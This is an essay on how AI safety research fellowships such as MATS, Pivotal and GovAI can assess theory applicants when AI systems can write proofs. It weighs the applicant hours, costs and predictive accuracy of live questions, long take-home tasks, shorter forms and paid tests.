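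The videos put most of the burden on authors, because reviewers don't have to watch them. Watching all 1,665 videos, at 25 minutes each, would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. A fellowship could ask for a much shorter recording, perhaps five minutes on the hardest step of a proof, and watch only those from applicants who are close to getting a place.

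But an applicant can rehearse a recording, and an AI system can write the script. Live questions are harder to prepare for. In a statement quoted in Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty recommends them for academic hiring. The group advises departments to consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. It recommends then testing how well the candidate understands these works, for example with a chalk talk or with longer and more mathematical interviews.

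The July 2026 line reflects how quickly things changed. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Amit Harlev (2026) describes how, in about half a year, mathematicians went from thinking that AI couldn't do research-level mathematics to thinking that it can solve many small and medium-sized research problems. A proof from 2024 is still fairly good evidence that its author can find proofs. But a fellowship that relied on older work would favour older applicants, since a second-year undergraduate may have nothing from before the change.

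Suppose an applicant submits a correct proof that the learner with 1,024 rules makes at most ten mistakes. The interviewer asks what happens if the learner finds out the right answer only on odd days. An applicant who understands the proof can see that the learner still makes at most ten mistakes on those days, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. Mistakes on even days have no limit, since two rules might agree on every odd day and disagree on every even one, and the learner would never find out which was right. Someone who has only memorised the proof may repeat the halving argument and answer ten, or guess 20.

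Questions like this measure whether an applicant understands a proof, but not whether they could have found it. An applicant who got the proof from an AI system and studied it for a weekend could answer well. If fellows will use AI to search for proofs anyway, testing understanding may be enough, because they will need to understand the AI's proofs and notice when one proves the wrong thing. A mentor who also wants to know whether the applicant can make discoveries has to pose a new problem and let them struggle with it. That takes more of the mentor's time and brings back the usual drawbacks of interviews, such as favoring confident speakers.

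### Allowing AI and grading judgement

Hume's take-home at Anthropic shows how difficult it is to allow AI and still learn something about the applicant. More than 1,000 candidates have taken the test since early 2024. The first version gave them four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. It worked well until May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 outperformed almost all of them in that time. Hume used the model to find where it began to struggle and started the second version there, with a two-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human score within the limit.

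Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still do vital work alongside AI and should be able to stand out in a test that allows it. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. Hume worried that Claude worked too fast for this. Candidates spent about half of the two hours understanding the problem, so anyone trying to steer Claude would always be behind, and the best strategy might be to watch it work.

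A new problem based on Hume's own work also failed as a test, because Claude knew the relevant tricks. Hume then wrote puzzles that use a tiny and very unusual instruction set, which Opus 4.5 could not solve. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well, but the puzzles are much less like the job. Hume described them in January 2026, and stronger models released since then may be able to solve them. Unfamiliar problems are even less likely to protect a test of theoretical work, because AI has now proved conjectures that nobody knew how to approach.

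A theory mentor could instead grade how well applicants judge and improve correct mathematics. For example, the mentor could give everyone the same three AI-written theorems about when one agent can trust another, all with valid proofs, and ask which is most worth building on. One theorem might assume that the trusted agent's goals never change. Another might allow them to change but require the first agent to predict every action of the second, so that it hardly needs trust. A good answer would explain which assumption makes its theorem less useful and how to weaken that assumption.

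Applicants can put this question to a model too, so the mentor should do so first, several times and with the strongest models available, and give credit only for what goes beyond those answers. Like Hume, the mentor would have to repeat this check whenever a better model came out. Harlev wants hiring committees to name the activities they think will stay valuable as AI improves, and to weight those activities heavily. A fellowship that did this would at least give applicants a fair idea of how to spend their time.

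Unrestricted AI use also favours applicants who can pay. Fortnow asks whether judging AI-assisted papers means rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models. A fellowship can make access equal by giving every applicant the same model and budget. Asking applicants to describe how they used AI is less reliable because, as Fortnow points out, people will word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, if they know they will be judged on them.

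## Applicant hours and the value of a longer test

Live questions and supervised tests cost mentors time, but applicants usually spend far more, mostly without pay. Three people who applied to MATS have published their hours. They seem to have applied mainly to empirical streams:

| Round | General form | Stream questions | Tests, follow-ups and interviews | Total hours | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
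| Summer 2024 | Quick | 6–7 | 24 | 31 | From five mentors |
| Winter 2026 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 22 | None |
| Autumn 2026 | 2 | 20–25 | 14 | 35–40 | From one stream |

Theory applicants now skip the standard tests of coding and research taste, but they still answer stream questions, which took more than half the time in the two later accounts.

The summer 2024 applicant's first wave had 18 mentors, ten of whom set questions. Some questions needed a few sentences and others several hundred words. Over three waves the applicant answered questions from 13 mentors, but only three of the twelve interview invitations came from those mentors. One offer came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had not had time to answer. The applicant concluded that written answers mattered less than expected. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by contrast, the autumn 2026 applicant calls the essays extremely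 important.

Both applicants may be right. The first had already worked on well-known AI safety projects and spent only about half an hour on each mentor's questions. The second had no machine-learning experience to list and spent about an hour and a half on each question. Mentors may rely on an essay mainly when the résumé leaves them undecided. If so, dropping written questions would mostly hurt applicants without credentials. But these are only two people, and MATS changed its selection process between their rounds.

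Each additional stream also adds hours. MATS doesn't cap the number of streams, and for winter 2026 it told people to apply to every stream that interested them. By the following autumn, it advised that more applications don't improve the results much. The autumn applicant ignored this, applied to nine streams and was rejected by eight. The applicant wrote about 1,000 words for a stream whose work they didn't find very exciting, and now recommends applying to three to five.

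A mentor who adds a question has to read the answers but doesn't see how long people spent writing them. Theory streams could save applicants time by sharing a question, so that they write one answer instead of five. Programmes can also save them time by accepting the same materials. The winter 2026 applicant spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes that season, and would have spent longer if Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, had not accepted the same references and coding score as MATS.

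### Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda asks everyone who applies to his interpretability stream to do a long task first. For the round that closed in August 2025, he told applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on a research problem of their choice. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary, and general study beforehand didn't count towards the limit.

Nanda grades the write-ups for clear writing, taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. He strongly recommends using language models, since fellows will use them, but rejects documents that read like careless AI output. Applicants can submit earlier interpretability work instead, though he holds it to a higher standard.

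The write-up replaces an interview. About 32 applicants go on to a paid five-week online phase that ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. The sprint largely determines which eight or so get a full fellowship. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gives the same numbers for the next round. Nanda pays for the longest test, but every applicant first does at least a day and a half of unpaid work.

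Nanda's reason is that the task lets him find the best applicants rather than just those who look good on paper, though he admits his assessments are still very noisy. In one earlier round, five of his eight fellows had little previous experience in interpretability. The time limit also keeps applicants from having to compete on hours, provided they respect it. Someone who secretly spends 60 hours will probably submit a better project, and Nanda would find it hard to detect the extra time.

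A theory mentor could copy the format but would have to grade it differently. After 12 hours, a theorist may have only a definition that didn't work and an explanation of why it didn't. If the mentor gives credit only for results, the grading will favour people who chose an easy problem.

### Shorter forms and paid tests

Pivotal is a nine-week research fellowship in London that accepts about 3% of applicants. For its summer 2026 round, it instead shortened the main form to less than an hour for most people and each mentor's section to 15–30 minutes. Only shortlisted applicants did a video interview, a work task set by the mentor and a personal interview.

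Pivotal shortened the forms partly because of a calculator it had built to help people decide whether to apply. The calculator showed that application time was a significant part of the cost for many of them. Its logic is roughly

value of applying = p × (F + I − A) + V − C

where p is the chance of acceptance, F is the stipend and other financial benefits, I is what the person thinks the experience is worth beyond the money, and A is what they would otherwise earn. V is a small allowance, £10, for what they learn from applying, and C is the value of the hours they spend on it.

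One of the calculator's fictional examples is an undergraduate with a 2% chance of getting a place, who would gain £12,500 from it after subtracting other earnings. At £20 an hour, a four-hour application costs £80, and applying is worth £180 on average. Another is a professional with a 10% chance, who would gain only £1,500 because the fellowship means giving up a good salary. At £60 an hour, a three-hour application costs £180, and applying loses £20 on average. If the application took two hours, the professional would gain £40 on average.

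Suppose both face a ten-hour application. The undergraduate still gains £60 by applying, but the professional loses £440, so the test would put off the applicant who is five times as likely to succeed. These results depend heavily on guesses about the intangible value. If the professional valued the experience at £15,000 instead of £10,000, they would gain £60 by applying. A long application therefore selects partly for enthusiasm, but also for applicants whose time is worth less.

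GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, pays applicants for the longer of its two tests. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, applicants submit a written application, and those selected take a reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who pass do a paid remote work test, followed by an interview and reference checks. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* also describes much the same sequence for people who want to work outside research.

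MATS has moved partly in this direction. It shortened the general application for summer 2026 so that most people could finish in one to two hours, and left other tests until later. MATS says the latest form takes a few hours, or more for people who choose several tracks. For its Residency, a separate programme for longer research projects, MATS invites shortlisted applicants to an interview or a paid work test.

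### Hours per place

The following calculation is illustrative but uses counts from the summer 2026 round. Of the people who had chosen the theory track, 229 reached the streams, 75 were ranked and 36 got offers, though some of those offers were probably for other tracks.

If all 229 applicants take a ten-hour test, they spend 2,290 hours, or 64 for each place. If they first take a one-hour screen and only the best 75 take the long test, the total is 229 + 750 = 979 hours, or 27 for each place. The 154 people who fail the screen spend one hour each instead of ten.

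Suppose a mentor needs 30 minutes to grade a long test and five minutes to grade a screen. Grading all the long tests takes about 115 hours, while the two-stage process takes about 57. If two mentors read each long test and then discuss it for 15 minutes, the totals rise to about 344 and 132 mentor-hours. The discussion may well be worth the time, since in the *TASTE* study a second reader seemed to help only after the two had talked.

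With a single reader, mentors spend 115 hours, which is 5% of the time applicants spend. A mentor who considers only their own workload will therefore tend to set tests that are too long.

The two-stage process also makes it much easier to pay people. Dovetail paid $200 for a project proposal in its first round. At that rate, paying all 229 people would cost $45,800, but paying 75 would cost $15,000, which is less than the $19,200 stipend of one MATS fellow. A programme with 36 fellows could probably afford that.

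### What accuracy buys

The extra hours are worthwhile only if they help mentors choose better fellows. Suppose a fellowship takes the top 16% of its pool, which is 36 of 229. If test scores follow a bell curve, these people score on average 1.53 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average.) Their later performance will be above the pool's average by

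r × 1.53

standard deviations, where r is the test's predictive validity. With r = 0.3 the gain is about 0.46, and with r = 0.5 it is about 0.77. The average fellow would then do better than roughly 68% of the pool in the first case and 78% in the second, compared with 50% if the fellowship drew names from a hat.

Suppose the one-hour screen has a validity of 0.3 and the ten-hour test 0.5, and that the two tests make unrelated errors:

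| Process | Applicant hours per place | Average fellow, in standard deviations above the pool |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour test only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Ten-hour test for everyone | 64 | 0.77 |
| One-hour screen, then ten-hour test for 75 | 27 | 0.72 |
| The same, but with a useless screen | 27 | 0.42 |

With a decent screen, the two-stage process saves 57% of the hours and loses very little accuracy. But if the screen is no better than chance, the programme selects slightly worse fellows than it would with only a decent one-hour test. This is a real risk for a take-home screen, since an AI system can answer most one-hour problems. A 20-minute interview with each of the 229 applicants would be harder to fake but would take 76 hours of mentors' time, four times as much as grading the short answers.

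Whether the extra accuracy justifies the hours depends on how much fellows differ in performance. Giving everyone the long test instead of the short one takes about 57 more applicant hours per place, or 12% of the 480 hours in a twelve-week fellowship, and raises the average fellow's performance by 0.31 standard deviations. If an hour of an applicant's time counts the same as an hour of a fellow's, the long test breaks even when one standard deviation of performance is worth about 39% of an average fellow's output. The two-stage process breaks even at about 17%. Researchers probably differ by more than that, so some kind of long test looks worthwhile on these assumptions, even though rejected applicants spend most of the hours and get none of the benefit.

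The assumptions are strong. Scores and performance must be normally distributed and linearly related, and everyone offered a place must accept it. Research output may be much more uneven, with a few theorists producing most of the valuable results. The validity must also hold across the whole applicant pool, not just among admitted fellows, and the pool must stay the same when the test gets longer. The pool might change, as the examples of the undergraduate and the professional show.

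Nobody knows how strongly theorists' test scores correlate with their later work, because measuring this would require a programme to follow many theorists who took the same test, including some it rejected. The nearest figures come from MATS, where the correlations between application data and mentors' ratings in three earlier rounds were about zero, 0.48 and 0.35 after correction for small samples. These figures cover whole applications, not single tests, and include fellows from every track. So 0.3 and 0.5 are reasonable values to try, but a given essay question or mathematics problem could easily have a lower correlation than either.

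It is also uncertain whether a longer test would be more accurate at all. Test designers use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate what happens when a test has k times as many questions of the same kind. It implies that the validity is multiplied by

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the short test's reliability, meaning the correlation between people's scores on two equivalent versions of it. Suppose the one-hour test has a validity of 0.3. If its reliability is also 0.3, so that luck has a large effect on the score, a test ten times as long would have a validity of about 0.49. If its reliability is 0.6, the longer test would reach only about 0.38, because the short one already measured most of what questions of that kind can measure. That may be why the second part of the MATS research-taste test added nothing to its predictions.

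This formula applies to ten separate one-hour problems. A single ten-hour project could be less reliable, because one unlucky choice of topic affects all ten hours. But it can show things that short problems can't, such as whether someone abandons a bad idea after six hours or keeps defending it. That is the best reason for a theory mentor to set a long task, and a reason to ask for a dated record of what the applicant tried as well as the final result.

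### Whom each kind of test excludes

A long unpaid test is hardest on people with jobs or dependants. The autumn 2026 applicant had about a week for the second stage, which took 24 to 29 hours, or roughly four hours a day on top of a software internship. Even a very able parent of small children might not manage that. Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to find time for his online phase.

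Paying applicants helps those who would otherwise lose wages, but it doesn't give free evenings to someone who cares for a relative. A later deadline might help carers more. A ten-hour test due in a week takes almost an hour and a half a day, while the same test due in a month takes 20 minutes a day. However, the programme would have to make its decision later, and applicants with free time might use the extra weeks to exceed the ten-hour limit.

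Short applications tend to exclude people without credentials, because a mentor who has little of an applicant's work to read will rely on the résumé. MATS lists relevant research or competence and credible references among the marks of its strongest candidates, and reports that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind. A self-taught student far from Berkeley or London may have neither the research nor the references, but could still prove a difficult result if the application asked for one.

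There is a little evidence that long tasks find people whom a central review misses. Streams ranked eight of the 14 Nanda trainees who failed the central review (57%). According to MATS, they ranked almost the same share of those who passed, five out of nine. All of these trainees had presumably done well on the long task, but the groups are small, and Nanda may have ranked people he had already chosen.

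Short forms probably do more harm in theory than in experimental work, because theory applicants' track records are a poorer guide. A sensible compromise would be to start with a short mathematical or conceptual problem that mentors grade without seeing the résumé. Applicants who already have a proof or essay could submit it instead of taking the long test, as Nanda allows for interpretability work. This would save some of the busiest applicants ten hours.

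### Whether the work is useful in itself

Nanda defends the length of his task partly by arguing that applicants benefit even if he rejects them. He thinks the task is a fairly realistic simulation of research, and says people often learn a lot and are surprised by how much they can do. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided on a research career.

People who enjoyed the task are more likely to write to him than people who resented it, so these reports probably make the task look better than it was for the typical applicant. But the argument is sound for anyone who would have tried a small research project anyway. They keep the result, can publish it or submit it elsewhere, and find out with little time spent whether they like the work. The argument is much weaker for an essay written for one stream, such as the 1,000-word essay the autumn applicant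 regretted.

Hebbar and Soares could have defended their prize problems in the same way. But much of the benefit of a useful answer could go to the mentors or the field, which is a reason to pay the people who produced it.

Applicants learn much more if someone tells them what went wrong. In the two-stage example, 39 people take the long test and don't get a place. Giving each of them ten minutes of feedback would take a mentor six and a half hours. Even one sentence naming the step where a proof fails, or the assumption an essay missed, would give the applicant something to work on before the next round.
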